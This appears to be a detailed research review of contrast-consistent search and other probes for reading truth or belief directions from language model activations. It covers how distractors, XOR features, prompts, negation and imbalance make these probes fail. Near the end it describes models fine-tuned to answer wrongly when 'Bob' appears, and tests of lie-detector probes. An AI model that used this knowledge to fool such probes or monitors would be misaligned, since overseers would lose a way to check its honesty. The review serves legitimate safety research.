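PCA finds the stronger of the two features. If the model stores the distractor as 3ab and truth as at, the differences are 6b and 2t. Their variances are 36 and 4, so PCA finds the distractor. It then predicts the random word perfectly, but the sentiment of the review only half of the time. If the distractor had a strength of only 0.5, its difference would be b, with a variance of 1, and PCA would find truth. Rescaling each number by its own spread would make the two features equally strong in this simple example, but it doesn't in a real model, which stores each feature across many numbers that also store other features.

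CCS is less predictable because it starts from random weights. With a weight of 1 on the distractor, the scores are 3 and −3, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, and the loss is 0.002. The same weight on truth gives probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27 and a loss of 0.07. But a weight of 3 on truth also gives a loss of 0.002, so CCS can reach a low loss along either direction.

In this simplified picture, the starting weights determine what the probe learns. If the weight on truth is more than three times as large as the weight on the distractor, truth determines the sign of every score at the start, and training strengthens that pattern. Otherwise, the probe learns the distractor. If both weights are drawn at random from the same normal distribution, the probe learns truth in about one run in five and the distractor in the rest. That would explain why the CCS runs split into two groups and the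 PCA runs, which always find the direction of greatest variance, do not.

The stated opinion fits the same scheme if b stands for Alice's word. The product ab is then 1 when the proposed answer repeats Alice's word and −1 when it does not, which is the "same word or different word" feature from the footnote. That feature is obviously useful to a model because repetition helps to predict text, but it is much harder to see why a model would represent whether "positive" goes with "Banana".

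### The exchange between Marks and Shah

Sam Marks, who had studied how language models represent true and false statements, raised this difficulty when the DeepMind results came out in December 2023. He pointed out that a probe for "Banana" should have a high loss and asked how the results were possible. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the paper, answered with the XOR explanation. He added that a model which represents a, b and their XOR along separate directions can compute any yes-or-no function of a and b with a weighted sum. That might be useful enough for models to do it routinely, though Shah did not claim that they do it for every pair of features.

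Marks thought this very unlikely, because it seemed to imply that ordinary probes should fail all the time. Suppose a model represents a and ab equally strongly, and someone trains a labelled probe to predict a using only texts where b is 1. In those texts ab always equals a, so the training data can't distinguish them and the probe learns the score a + ab. When b is −1, ab equals −a, so the score is always zero. A sentiment probe trained on film reviews would then be useless on product reviews, since at least one feature the model represents has changed. In practice, probes often work reasonably well on new kinds of text.

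Shah replied that a plain feature is usually stronger than an XOR feature. If the model stores 3a and ab, the probe gives them weights in the ratio 3 to 1, and its score is 9a + ab. This is 10a in the training texts, where b = 1, and 8a in the new ones, where b = −1, so the answers do not change. CCS is a special case because normalisation deliberately removes a, the strongest feature, and leaves the probe to choose among the XOR features.

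In January 2024, Marks ran an experiment on LLaMA-2-13B to try to prove Shah wrong. Marks took statements about the locations of cities, such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada", together with their negations, and put "Alice:" before half of these texts and "Bob:" before the rest. Marks then trained linear probes, using labels, on the layer 14 activations at the final full stop. Marks trained one probe to predict whether a text had exactly one of two features (their XOR), which were beginning with "Alice" and containing the word "not". Marks had chosen these features because their XOR seemed useless to the model.

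The probe worked almost perfectly. It also worked after Marks centred the negated and non-negated statements separately, which stopped a linear probe from reading "not" itself. Marks got similar results with the names at the end of the text, and with random passages followed by "true" or "false" and then by "banana" or "shed". The XOR was linearly readable with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy in every case Marks examined, and Marks conceded that Shah had been right.

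The tests also supported Shah's point about strength. The presence of "not" appeared in the first principal component of the activations and the name in the third, while their XOR appeared only from about the sixth. A truth probe that Marks trained on Alice's statements also worked on Bob's. But CCS can still learn the XOR despite its weakness in the full activations, because centring and subtraction remove the stronger features first.

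Marks then shuffled the weights of LLaMA-2-13B, which destroys what the model learned in training but keeps the overall size and spread of its weights. Probes could still detect the name and the word "not", because a given word enters even a scrambled network in the same way each time. But the probe for their XOR could not beat 75%, the accuracy of detecting whether at least one of the two features is present, which is wrong only when both are. So the XOR features seem to result from something the model learns, not just from passing text through a very large network.

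### What might produce XOR features

Nobody has established why a trained model would represent the XOR of unrelated features. Marks thought the most likely explanation was that XOR features are by-products of more useful ones. For example, it is useful for a model to represent that the first name "Michael" and the last name "Jordan" occur together. If a and b are features with values of 1 or 0, their XOR equals a + b minus twice the feature "both a and b". A probe can therefore read the XOR from any model that represents a, b and their combination, even if the model never computes the XOR itself. For an unrelated pair such as "Alice" and "not", many other features would each have to carry a little information about the combination, and Marks found it surprising that this could add up to nearly perfect accuracy.

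Theoretical work has made this explanation more plausible. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) describes a single layer that makes "both a and b" readable for every pair of features, using far fewer units than there are pairs, provided that only a few features are present at a time. Each unit detects whether at least two features from a random subset are present, and averaging the units whose subsets contain both a and b gives the answer for that pair.

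Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a small network on this task with 100 input features, three of which were present at a time. In the solution it learned, every unit contributed to every pair, unlike in the theoretical solution. Newgas trained the network only on "both a and b", but a weighted sum of the same units could also give the XOR or any other function of the two. The XOR needed much larger weights than a or b alone. Training methods usually penalise large weights, so an ordinary probe would tend to learn a or b rather than their XOR. This would explain why probes carry over to new texts even though XOR features exist.

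One of Newgas's results is hard to reconcile with Marks's shuffling test. When Newgas fixed the first layer at random values and trained only the readout, the readout weights followed a similar pattern, which suggests that random weights are enough to make XORs readable. Marks found that they were not enough in LLaMA-2-13B. In a quick experiment with random networks, Roger found that XORs became readable only when the input contained many copies of the same features. Differences in how redundantly networks store their input may therefore explain the conflicting results, but no one has tested this in a large model.

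Other people suggested that models compute many combinations in their early layers because the ones a text will require cannot be determined that early. Another suggestion was that a model computes *a* slightly differently when *b* is present, which would leave a trace of the combination. Both could be true. Marks's experiments cannot distinguish between them, because a probe can detect a feature that the model never uses.

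It is also unclear how general the phenomenon is, though it cannot extend to all combinations. If N features occur in every possible mixture, a linear probe can read the XOR of every subset only if the activation has at least 2^(N/2) numbers. For 25 features this is about 5,800, and an activation in LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120. Shah guessed that models mostly represent XORs of pairs only, and 25 features have 300 pairs. Even for pairs, someone tried to reproduce Marks's result with a different model, combining "Alice" or "Bob" with the sentiment of Amazon reviews, and reached no more than 75% accuracy in early attempts. Marks's successes involved mostly simple features such as the presence of a word, and less obvious features may combine less often.

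### Whether artificial distractors matter

One objection is that Farquhar and colleagues created the failures they found, by putting a random word exactly where the probe reads the activation or by telling the model that everyone copies Alice. They admit that the first two experiments are artificial. The same methods predicted sentiment accurately on the unmodified film reviews, so the experiments do not show that distractors produced the accuracy Burns and colleagues had reported.

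The "Banana" experiments do refute the more ambitious claim that the consistency of truth guides CCS. If it did, adding the word should have made no difference, because the reviews, the right answers and the logic connecting them were all unchanged. A single counterexample, however contrived, is enough to show that the method follows whichever feature is strong enough.

The worked example suggests when this would happen in practice. The distractor has to vary within the dataset. If every text ended in "Banana", ab would equal a, and centring would remove it. The model also has to represent the distractor's XOR with the proposed answer about as strongly as truth, or more strongly. Accidental patterns could meet all of these conditions, for example if some questions in a dataset start with "What" and others with "Why". Opinions like Alice's are common in real conversations, since people often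 tell a model what they think before asking for its view. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) used more realistic data in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, and most methods still found the most salient feature, such as political leaning, instead of the one specified in the prompt.

A natural distractor would also be harder to notice than a planted one. Farquhar and colleagues chose Alice's stated opinions at random, so a probe that followed them dropped to 50% accuracy, which revealed the problem. If Alice were right about 90% of the reviews, the same probe would be 90% accurate and would pass an evaluation based on accuracy.

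XOR features offer an alternative explanation for some of CCS's original successes. Marks had long wondered how the fairly weak models in the first CCS experiments could understand such convoluted prompts well enough to judge whether a statement about a review was true, but the models may not have needed to understand them. If a model represents whether exactly one of "awesome" and "positive" occurs in a text, that feature alone is a good indicator of whether the proposed label is wrong. A few such features could give high accuracy on film reviews without any general representation of truth. Marks did not test this possibility on those models, and it would not easily explain good results on questions where individual words are weak clues to the answer.

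## Do the results hold across prompts, models and datasets?

The accuracy of contrast-consistent search (CCS) can depend on the user's choice of prompt wording, model, layer and question set, as well as on planted distractors. These choices should not matter much if the probe measures what the model knows.

### What other researchers reproduced

CCS's high accuracy on easy tasks held up in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*. Roger reran CCS on two of the original models, UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only datasets on which a supervised probe was at least 90% accurate. A single CCS probe trained on all of these datasets did about as well as separate probes for each, and reached 92% accuracy in UnifiedQA. CCS can therefore find a feature that several tasks share, although untrained random probes averaged 75% on some of these datasets.

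Roger also warned that both public copies of the original code contained major bugs, and used a modified version for the new experiments. The bugs probably do not explain the method's success, because Farquhar and colleagues wrote their own training set-up and also got accurate probes from unmodified film reviews.

Both replications favoured datasets on which CCS was likely to work. Roger left out datasets on which a supervised probe did poorly. Farquhar and colleagues used three of the original ten, excluding the others for legal reasons or because Burns and colleagues had reported poor accuracy on them. With the default prompt, Chinchilla's probes were still not very accurate on one of the three, BoolQ (questions about passages).

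Schouten and Bloem ran CCS from 30 random starts on Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, and covered a wider range of tasks. The table gives the average accuracy at the answer token in a middle layer, and how much it varied between starts.

| Dataset | Average accuracy (%) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 | 0 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 | 0 |
| Locations of cities | 99 | 0 |
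| Amazon reviews | 93 | 0 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 87 | 0 |
| EntailmentBank (school science) | 79 | 10 |
| SNLI (descriptions of pictures) | 71 | 14 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 59 | 6 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 54 | 6 |

On the first five datasets, the starting weights made almost no difference. On the next two, a probe could be good or nearly useless depending on its starting weights, and on the last two, most probes did little better than guessing. Reading the activations at the full stop raised the average on SNLI to 85% but did not help with COPA or RTE. Keeping only the run with the lowest loss, as Burns and colleagues did, might avoid some of the bad runs, but these averages do not show how often.

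### The wording before the question

Farquhar and colleagues tested the effect of prompt wording using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Their default prompt contained a question, an answer chosen at random to be right or wrong, and a request to say whether the answer was true or false. One text in each contrast pair ended in "True" and the other in "False".

Farquhar and colleagues compared this prompt with two longer ones. One began with instructions to interpret each question literally, research it carefully and avoid "falling prey to any common myths". In the other, a "Professor Smith" had received the same instructions. The text came from the creators of TruthfulQA, who had found that it helped models write better answers, so Farquhar and colleagues had not designed it to break the probes.

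In Chinchilla, accuracy was poor with the default prompt and better with either of the longer ones, especially for PCA on differences and k-means. The instructions helped even without the professor. The other models showed less of a pattern. Most of the T5-11B probes did no better than chance with any of the prompts. In T5-FLAN-XXL, the clearest difference was that k-means did best with the professor prompt.

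Farquhar and colleagues argue that the added text is irrelevant and should make no difference to a probe that detects knowledge. Although the text doesn't change the right answers, it may affect what the model computes. Given only a question about a popular myth, a model may work out what an ordinary writer would accept as true. The instructions make it more likely that the writer is well informed. Burns and colleagues say that CCS works only if the model evaluates the truth of the text while processing it, and a prompt could well affect whether it does.

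That defence does not help anyone choose a prompt. Farquhar and colleagues could tell that the default prompt was worse because they had the correct answers. On questions that nobody can answer, two prompts may produce confident probes that disagree, and neither the CCS loss nor the logic behind it shows which prompt brings out the model's knowledge.

Burns and colleagues measured something different when they found that CCS is less sensitive to wording than the model's own answers, so their finding doesn't necessarily contradict these results. They trained a single probe on all of a dataset's prompts and compared its accuracy from prompt to prompt. Before training, they also normalised each prompt separately, which removed some of the differences between prompts. Their result shows that a single probe can be about equally accurate on several wordings it was trained on. Farquhar and colleagues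 trained a new set of probes for each wording, so their result shows how much the choice of wording affects which probe training produces.

The prompts in the original experiments were mostly different ways to pose the same task, whereas the professor prompt changes who appears to be answering. Training on several prompts does not seem to explain CCS's accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues compared training on one prompt with training on several on their three main datasets and found only small differences, some favoring one prompt and some favoring several. They did not test whether several prompts would have helped on TruthfulQA.

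In the original results, CCS reduced the standard deviation across prompts in five of the six models. In UnifiedQA, for example, it fell from 7.1 points with calibrated zero-shot prompting to 2.7 with CCS. It rose from 2.7 to 3.3 in T0, which is not counted in the average. Low accuracy can also produce a small spread, since a probe that always guesses scores about 50% with every prompt. GPT-J had the smallest spread of the six models, 2.5 points, and also the lowest CCS accuracy.

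### Text after the answer

In nearly all of the original experiments, the text ended with the answer. Roger added a short suffix. A probe that detects whether a statement is true should still do so when a few more words follow the statement.

In UnifiedQA, the suffixes made no difference, whether Roger used the last layer of the encoder or one eight layers earlier. In GPT-J, adding a full stop did not reduce accuracy, but accuracy at the last layer sometimes fell sharply after "That's right!" or "Mark for this question:". Eight layers earlier, CCS was much less affected by the same suffixes.

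Roger tentatively suggests that the two models use their layers differently. UnifiedQA's encoder builds a representation of the text for the decoder to use, so its last layer should still contain information about truth. GPT-J's last layer is used to predict the next word. Information about whether a proposed answer is right may help with that prediction immediately after the answer. After "Mark for this question:", however, the next word is probably a mark, and the model may have dropped much of what it computed about the statement.

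Supervised probes complicate this explanation, because the suffixes did not reduce their accuracy even at GPT-J's last layer. The information was still in the activations, and Roger could not explain why. It may have become less prominent without disappearing, which would affect CCS but not a probe trained with labels. The failure can also occur without a distractor that varies between reviews, as "Banana" and "Shed" did. The probe cannot use a suffix that is the same in every text to sort the questions, but the suffix can still make truth harder to find.

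### Models that predict the next word

Burns had already noted that CCS seemed less reliable on autoregressive models, which predict each word from the words before it. GPT-J was the only such model in the original experiments.

However, GPT-J did poorly on the tasks overall, with the lowest zero-shot accuracy and the lowest supervised ceiling of the six models. A fairer comparison divides CCS's lead over guessing by the supervised probe's lead. For GPT-J, this gives (61.7 − 50) ÷ (78.1 − 50), or 42%. The result is 41% for RoBERTa, which is not autoregressive, 62% for T5, and about 80% for DeBERTa and UnifiedQA. By this measure, CCS fell well short of the supervised probe in GPT-J but did about as well as in RoBERTa, and one model is not enough to show that autoregressive training was the cause.

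Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang (2023), in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, investigated why CCS performs poorly on autoregressive models. They improved its performance by repeating changes that Belrose and Mallen had made earlier that year, and studied the effect of putting several worked examples in the prompt. To find out where CCS adds anything, they compared it with answers decoded from the model's intermediate layers, the technique Halawi and colleagues had used on misleading examples. They also implemented Burns and colleagues' idea of using "and" to decide which group of statements is true.

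Later work got good results on two autoregressive models, Llama-2-7B and Chinchilla, so the method does not fail on such models in general. Chinchilla's probes did well on film reviews with default prompts. The choice of layer may explain part of the difference from GPT-J. Burns and colleagues used GPT-J's last layer, whereas the good results on the other two models come from layers much further from the output. But in the original paper's comparison, GPT-J's middle layers were only very slightly better than its last, so the choice of layer cannot fully explain the difference when the text ends in the answer.

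Another possible cause is word matching, which may also explain some of CCS's successes on film reviews. If an autoregressive model mainly represents whether the label matches the positive or negative words before it, the label "positive" will match a review that reads "This movie makes a great doorstop", even though the review is negative. A supervised probe can learn to ignore such a feature if the labels contradict it often enough, but CCS has no labels to correct it.

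### Negated sentences

The standard example of a contrast pair is a plain statement and its negation, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Most of the original datasets used longer prompts ending in one of two possible labels. Levinstein and Herrmann tested CCS on plain statements about science and companies, paired with their negations, using LLaMA-30B, an autoregressive model with 60 layers.

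The probes reached a very low loss, but their accuracy ranged from 50% to 57% across training runs, barely above the guaranteed minimum of 50%. The table shows three of the layers.

| Layer | CCS loss | Accuracy | Average output, plain statements | Average output, negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (last) | 0.009 | 55.2% | 0.968 | 0.035 |
| 56 | 0.003 | 56.8% | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| 52 | 0.013 | 50.2% | 0.389 | 0.601 |

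All three losses are far below the baseline of 0.20, so by the method's own standard these are excellent probes. The last two columns show that the probes in layers 60 and 56 gave nearly every plain statement a probability close to 1 and nearly every negated one a probability close to 0, although only about half of each kind were true. These two probes were detecting the word "not" or its equivalent. The probe in layer 52 achieved a low loss in some other way, which was no more closely related to truth.

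Normalisation is supposed to prevent probes from taking this shortcut. Levinstein and Herrmann normalised the activations as Burns and colleagues had, and it did not help. However, their probes were non-linear, with a hidden layer of 100 units. Such probes can still separate two groups that have the same average but differ in shape, which a linear probe cannot do. Levinstein and Herrmann tried other settings with similar outcomes, and chose this kind of probe to illustrate them. The accuracy figures are therefore stronger evidence against CCS as usually practised than the shortcut is.

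Probes trained with labels also failed on negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann reconstructed a method by Azaria and Mitchell, who had trained small neural networks to classify statements as true or false from a model's activations. They first trained the probes only on plain statements about other topics, then tested them on negated ones. They then tried adding the plain versions of the test statements and some negated statements from the other subject to the training data. The ranges cover the same three layers.

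| Subject | Plain statements | Negated statements, first attempt | Negated statements, second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

If a probe completely ignored "not", every correct answer on a plain statement would become wrong on its negation, and accuracy on the science statements would fall from about 82% to about 18%. The actual accuracy of 37% to 41% suggests that the probes either responded partly to negation or relied on another property that correlates with truth only in plain statements. Labels did not prevent this because the training data contained too few examples in which truth and the other property differed.

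Later work has largely solved the problem for supervised probes. *Truth is universal* presents a classifier that distinguishes simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy and is designed to handle negated statements too. Schouten and Bloem confirmed a related finding that models encode truth and polarity (whether a sentence is plain or negated) together in a small shared set of directions. A single direction found from plain statements may therefore mix the two, and adding labeled negated statements makes it possible to separate them.

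### Statements in context

People rarely want to check an isolated sentence. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) examined how probes respond to the sentences that come before a statement. The probability that the statement is true should change with relevant information but not with irrelevant information.

They used two datasets. In SNLI, a text might describe a picture as "Four children are playing in some water" and then claim that the children are wet. In EntailmentBank, each text gives a school science question, some relevant facts and a proposed answer. Every text ends with the word "correct" or "incorrect", describing the claim or answer, and the two versions form a contrast pair.

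The researchers measured how far a relevant premise moved the probe's output compared with no premise. Then they replaced the premise with random letters or an unrelated sentence, and divided the resulting change by the change from the relevant premise. An ideal probe would score close to 0, and a score of 1 means the irrelevant text had as large an effect as the relevant premise. These are the results for the most accurate CCS probes on Llama-2-7B.

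| Dataset | Premises in the training texts | Accuracy | Effect of random letters | Effect of an unrelated premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | No | 71% | 0.95 | 1.08 |
| EntailmentBank | Yes | 91% | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| SNLI | No | 70% | 1.04 | 1.22 |
| SNLI | Yes | 92% | 0.49 | 0.71 |

Probes trained without premises responded only slightly, and about equally, to relevant and irrelevant text. On EntailmentBank, a supporting premise raised the average probability they gave a claim only from 0.50 to 0.58. The results for probes trained with premises are more troubling. These probes were over 90% accurate, but their probabilities still shifted about half as much for meaningless letters as for real evidence. Ordinary, unrelated facts had a larger effect than the letters. This is harder to justify, because an unrelated fact gives a reader no reason to doubt the text's other judgements,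 whereas nonsense labelled "correct" might.

The CCS probe for SNLI also mishandled negated premises. It gave claims an average probability of 0.87 when the description supporting them was labelled "correct", and 0.82 when the same description was labelled "incorrect". With no description, the average was 0.51. The probe may have tracked little more than whether the claim matched the description. On EntailmentBank, where the model could also use facts from its training, labelling the premises "incorrect" lowered the average from 0.86 to 0.56.

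SNLI also has a known flaw, which is that one can often guess the right label from the claim alone. A variant of CCS trained without premises reached 63% accuracy on SNLI, even though the premises had almost no effect on its output. Accuracy above 50% on this dataset therefore does not show that a probe detects how the two sentences relate.

Probes trained with labels shared the main weakness, sensitivity to irrelevant context. Logistic regression reached 93% on EntailmentBank without seeing premises in training, but random letters affected it slightly more than relevant premises did (1.04), and unrelated premises nearly as much (0.90). This sensitivity therefore comes partly from the model's activations or from the use of a single direction, not just from the CCS loss.

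Schouten and colleagues also found evidence that Llama-2-13B uses these directions. When they moved the activations of premises towards "false" along a direction that a probe had found, the probabilities of claims that the premises supported fell by up to about ten percentage points, and those of claims that the premises contradicted rose. A direction can therefore affect how the model reasons from one sentence to the next even if it also responds to text that is irrelevant to whether a claim is true.

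Context can also change whose view of the truth a probe follows. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight existing lie-detection probes on 8,916 responses they collected from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the probes failed, particularly at telling right answers from wrong ones under the same character prompt. These failures are close to what Farquhar and colleagues had feared from simulated characters, and they affect a much broader range of probes than CCS.

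### The share of "yes" answers

A less obvious condition for the original results is that half of the right answers in every dataset were "Yes" and half were "No", or the equivalent labels. This balance matters, even though each contrast pair contains one true and one false text, because normalisation averages the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts separately.

Suppose that truth adds 1 to an activation along some direction and falsehood subtracts 1, and that "Yes" is the right answer to a share q of the questions. The "Yes" texts are then at 1 with probability q and at −1 with probability 1 − q, so their average is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1. Subtracting it moves the true texts to 2(1 − q) and the false ones to −2q. The variance that remains is

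q[2(1 − q)]² + (1 − q)(2q)² = 4q(1 − q).

The "No" texts give the same result with the signs reversed.

| Share of "Yes" answers | Average subtracted | "Yes" text when true | "Yes" text when false | Variance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 0.6 | −1.4 | 0.84 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.2 | −1.8 | 0.36 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.02 | −1.98 | 0.04 |

If the right answer to every question is "Yes", all the "Yes" texts are true and all the "No" texts are false. Normalisation then removes the difference between true and false texts together with the difference in the last word, and no method that uses the normalised activations can recover it.

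A partial imbalance between "Yes" and "No" answers causes two problems. First, it lowers the variance of truth relative to that of distractors. In the earlier example with "Banana" and "Shed", the distractor was half as strong as truth. The differences between paired texts had a variance of 4 for truth and 1 for the distractor, so PCA found truth. If 95% of the answers are "Yes", the variance of truth falls to 4 × 0.19 = 0.76 while that of the distractor stays at 1, so PCA finds the distractor.

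Second, even a probe that finds the direction of truth will make more mistakes on an unbalanced dataset, because real activations vary from question to question. Suppose the true "Yes" text of a difficult question is at 0.5 instead of 1. In a balanced dataset it stays at 0.5, on the right side of zero. If 90% of the answers are "Yes", subtracting an average of about 0.8 moves it to −0.3, and the probe answers "No". The rare "No" questions are far from zero, so the probe is less likely to get them wrong, and most of its errors are "Yes" questions that it answers "No". CCS can increase its weights to make up for the weaker signal, but that also magnifies all the other variation along the same direction.

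The effect of imbalance between the two answers depends on the dataset. In a 2023 replication attempt, researchers created an imbalance by removing some of the examples with one answer. Accuracy on film reviews fell as the imbalance grew. The effect was milder on RTE, and CCS stayed surprisingly accurate on some other datasets. In a 2026 experiment, imbalance did little harm on a dataset of mathematics questions.

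Balancing a dataset also requires information that an unsupervised method is not supposed to have, because someone must know the answers to select equal numbers of "Yes" and "No" questions. The labels aren't used to train the probe directly, but they determine which examples it is trained on and keep the subtracted averages from being skewed. This uses more label information than the single bit needed to decide which of the probe's two answers means "true". Farquhar and colleagues also balanced their datasets.

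Some tasks can be balanced without labels. If a question offers two options, such as two possible topics for a short description, putting them in random order makes each position right about half the time. Questions about danger are harder to balance, because the right answer to "Is this plan catastrophic?" should nearly always be "No", and the diamond in the SmartVault is nearly always still there. Asking "Is the diamond still there?" half the time and "Is the diamond gone?" the other half would make "Yes" and "No" correct equally often. But if the diamond is there 99% of the time, a probe that detects only which question was asked will be 99% accurate, and wrong in every case where someone has taken the diamond.

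## Can one direction be identified as the model's belief?

Burns guessed that a model would have only a few truth-like features, so one to three bits of information would be enough to pick out the model's own belief. Roger tested this on UnifiedQA and GPT-J three months after the original paper, in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*. To count as the model's belief, a direction must also keep tracking the same thing when the model gives wrong answers or plays a character. Other researchers have since tested that.

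### How well untrained probes do

On some of the easy datasets, the untrained random probes that Roger compared with contrast-consistent search (CCS) averaged 75% accuracy.

The 75% figure depends on truth-disambiguation, which means choosing the more accurate of the two possible labellings. Without this step, a random direction and its opposite would average 50%. But the step cannot produce 75% by itself, since it would raise the expected accuracy of random answers to 400 test questions to only about 52%. Many random directions must therefore carry information about the right answers.

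In a simplified model, the difference between the two activations in a pair is a fixed vector plus normally distributed noise spread over many dimensions. The vector points one way when the right answer is "Yes" and the opposite way when it is "No". If the vector accounts for a share r of the total variance, a random direction (reversed if its accuracy is below ½) has an average accuracy of ½ + arctan(√(r/(1 − r)))/π.

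| Share of the variance due to the right answer | Average accuracy of a random direction |
|---|---|
| 1% | 53% |
| 10% | 60% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 90% | 90% |

In this model, an average of 75% means that the right answer accounts for half of the variation in the differences. In a comment on Roger's post, Burns similarly took the result as further evidence that accurate directions can be very salient. But Burns doubted that the result would hold for most models and datasets, because UnifiedQA was trained to answer questions. Burns also remembered seeing nearly chance-level results in another setting.

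They also disagreed about how to describe the gap. Roger wrote that CCS beat random probes, but not by a huge margin. Burns answered that going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts errors fivefold, from 25% to 5%. That is a large practical gain, but 25 of the 45 points by which such a probe beats guessing are present before any training, so they are not evidence for the CCS loss.

### Twenty perpendicular directions

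To find out whether CCS had found the only good direction, Roger used recursive CCS, a procedure suggested by Nora Belrose. It runs CCS repeatedly, requiring each new direction to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

In UnifiedQA, with all the datasets combined, the first probe was 92% accurate and the second 91%. Accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds, so there are at least 20 perpendicular directions that do about equally well. Roger added that combinations of good directions are often good too. If each of the 20 directions can be included or left out, there are 2²⁰ possible combinations, and choosing one takes 20 bits rather than one to three.

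Roger then removed a different direction, the difference between the average activations of the true and false texts. Accuracy fell to about 50% for both CCS and supervised probes. This suggests that the information lies along a single direction, whereas the earlier experiment suggested that it lies along at least 20.

An example adapted from one Roger gave in the comments shows how both can be true. Suppose an activation has four numbers, each about 1 for a true text and about −1 for a false one. The difference between the average activations for true and false texts then points along (1, 1, 1, 1), and removing that direction means subtracting the mean of the four numbers from each of them.

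| Text | Activation | Without the first number | Without the difference between averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | (1.1, 0.9, 1.2, 0.8) | (0, 0.9, 1.2, 0.8) | (0.1, −0.1, 0.2, −0.2) |
| False | (−0.9, −1.2, −0.8, −1.1) | (0, −1.2, −0.8, −1.1) | (0.1, −0.2, 0.2, −0.1) |

A probe can get the right answer from any one of the four numbers, and their four directions are perpendicular to each other. Removing one direction leaves the other three, but only noise remains after removing the direction they share.

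CCS need not find the shared direction, because a probe that reads a single number can already have a low loss. Logistic regression has the same limitation. Burns therefore agreed that CCS is a poor tool for experiments that try to delete a model's information about truth. As an improvement, Burns suggested using CCS to sort the texts into two groups and then taking the difference between the groups' averages, which needs no labels.

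CCS found roughly the same direction from each of ten random starts on a single dataset, at least where it was accurate, so repeating it would not have revealed the other directions.

### Whether the directions give different answers

Burns replied that the original paper had never claimed to find a unique direction. Burns cared about how many directions sort statements differently. If true and false texts form two well-separated clusters, many planes can pass between them, and all of them produce the same two groups. Twenty such directions amount to one candidate belief, so choosing among them requires no information.

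This is a good answer to the 20-bit argument, and the accuracy figures partly support it. If one probe is right 92% of the time and another 91%, they can disagree on at most 17% of the questions. But the questions came from ordinary datasets, where popular belief is nearly always right, so a probe for truth and a probe for popular belief would give almost the same answers. To tell whether the directions represent different things, someone would have to compare them on questions where popular belief is wrong.

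Burns also took the drop to 50% as a sign that there is only one truth-like feature. Another commenter objected that the drop might come from linear algebra rather than from anything about language models. In artificial data with two independent dimensions that each partly predicted the label, removing the difference between the class averages also left a linear classifier with nothing to use. The removal gives the two classes the same average, which usually prevents a linear classifier from separating them, however many features there were. Roger agreed that the effect is not specific to neural networks, but noted exceptions in which a few extreme points determine the averages. The experiment is therefore compatible with one truth-like feature or with several.

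Later studies that used labels make it less likely that a single direction represents a model's belief. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, looked for sets of perpendicular directions in which each direction controls a model's answers about simple facts. Adding such a direction should turn "No" into "Yes" on a false statement, and removing it should turn "Yes" into "No" on a true one. In Qwen2.5-7B, random mixtures of five perpendicular directions changed the answer every time, while in the much smaller Gemma-2-2B they did so 27% of the time. However, adding a direction always pushes the model towards "Yes", so some of these directions may control which word the model outputs without representing truth.

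*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) found that in small models, the best single direction falls further behind a full linear probe as the share of facts the model cannot produce rises. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) that truth directions emerge in earlier layers for factual questions than for reasoning tasks, and that merely instructing the model to judge correctness changes them significantly.

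### Accurate answers from inconsistent probes

If CCS finds truth by the consistency of true answers, its probes should also be consistent on new questions. Roger measured the CCS loss on test pairs and found that it was sometimes above 0.20, the loss of a probe that outputs 0.4 for every input. The probes had overfitted the training pairs. On new pairs, they often gave both answers a high probability of being true, or both a low one.

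Probes with a high loss could still be accurate because CCS averages its two estimates. Suppose the right answer is "Yes" and the probe gives p⁺ = 0.99 and p⁻ = 0.90. The consistency loss is (0.99 + 0.90 − 1)² = 0.79 and the confidence loss is 0.90² = 0.81, for a total of 1.60. The averaged prediction is ½(0.99 + 0.10) = 0.545, so the probe correctly answers "Yes". If one pair in five is like this and the probe answers the others correctly with no loss, the average loss is 0.32 even though every answer is right.

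The original paper included a more favorable figure, in which most predictions were close to 0 or 1. The figure used the training pairs, and Burns acknowledged that this had been left out of the paper by mistake. He did not think the difference between training and test data was very important here, because CCS needs no labels, so the questions of interest can always be added to the training data, and because accuracy matters more than loss.

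That is reasonable as long as someone can measure accuracy. On questions nobody can answer, only the loss can be checked. Training on those questions makes the loss less informative, because a probe with more weights than examples can reach a low loss by memorising. Levinstein and Herrmann had found probes with a very low loss that were hardly better than guessing, and Roger found accurate probes with a high loss, so the loss is a poor guide to whether a probe has found the truth. Roger recommended more data or stronger regularisation, which penalises large weights. Without any regularisation, the test loss was much worse and accuracy somewhat lower.

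### Models trained to be wrong when "Bob" appears

To serve the method's original purpose, a direction that gives right answers must keep giving them when the model's output is wrong. The misleading prefixes in the first experiments hardly tested this. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues therefore trained models to give wrong answers on cue.

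The researchers fine-tuned eight language models separately on 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it contains "Bob". For example, when the prompt contains "Bob", a model trained on addition accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, and a model trained on product reviews calls a review positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words. They also ranked the questions by difficulty, for instance by the size of the numbers to be added, and called the bottom quarter easy and the top quarter hard.

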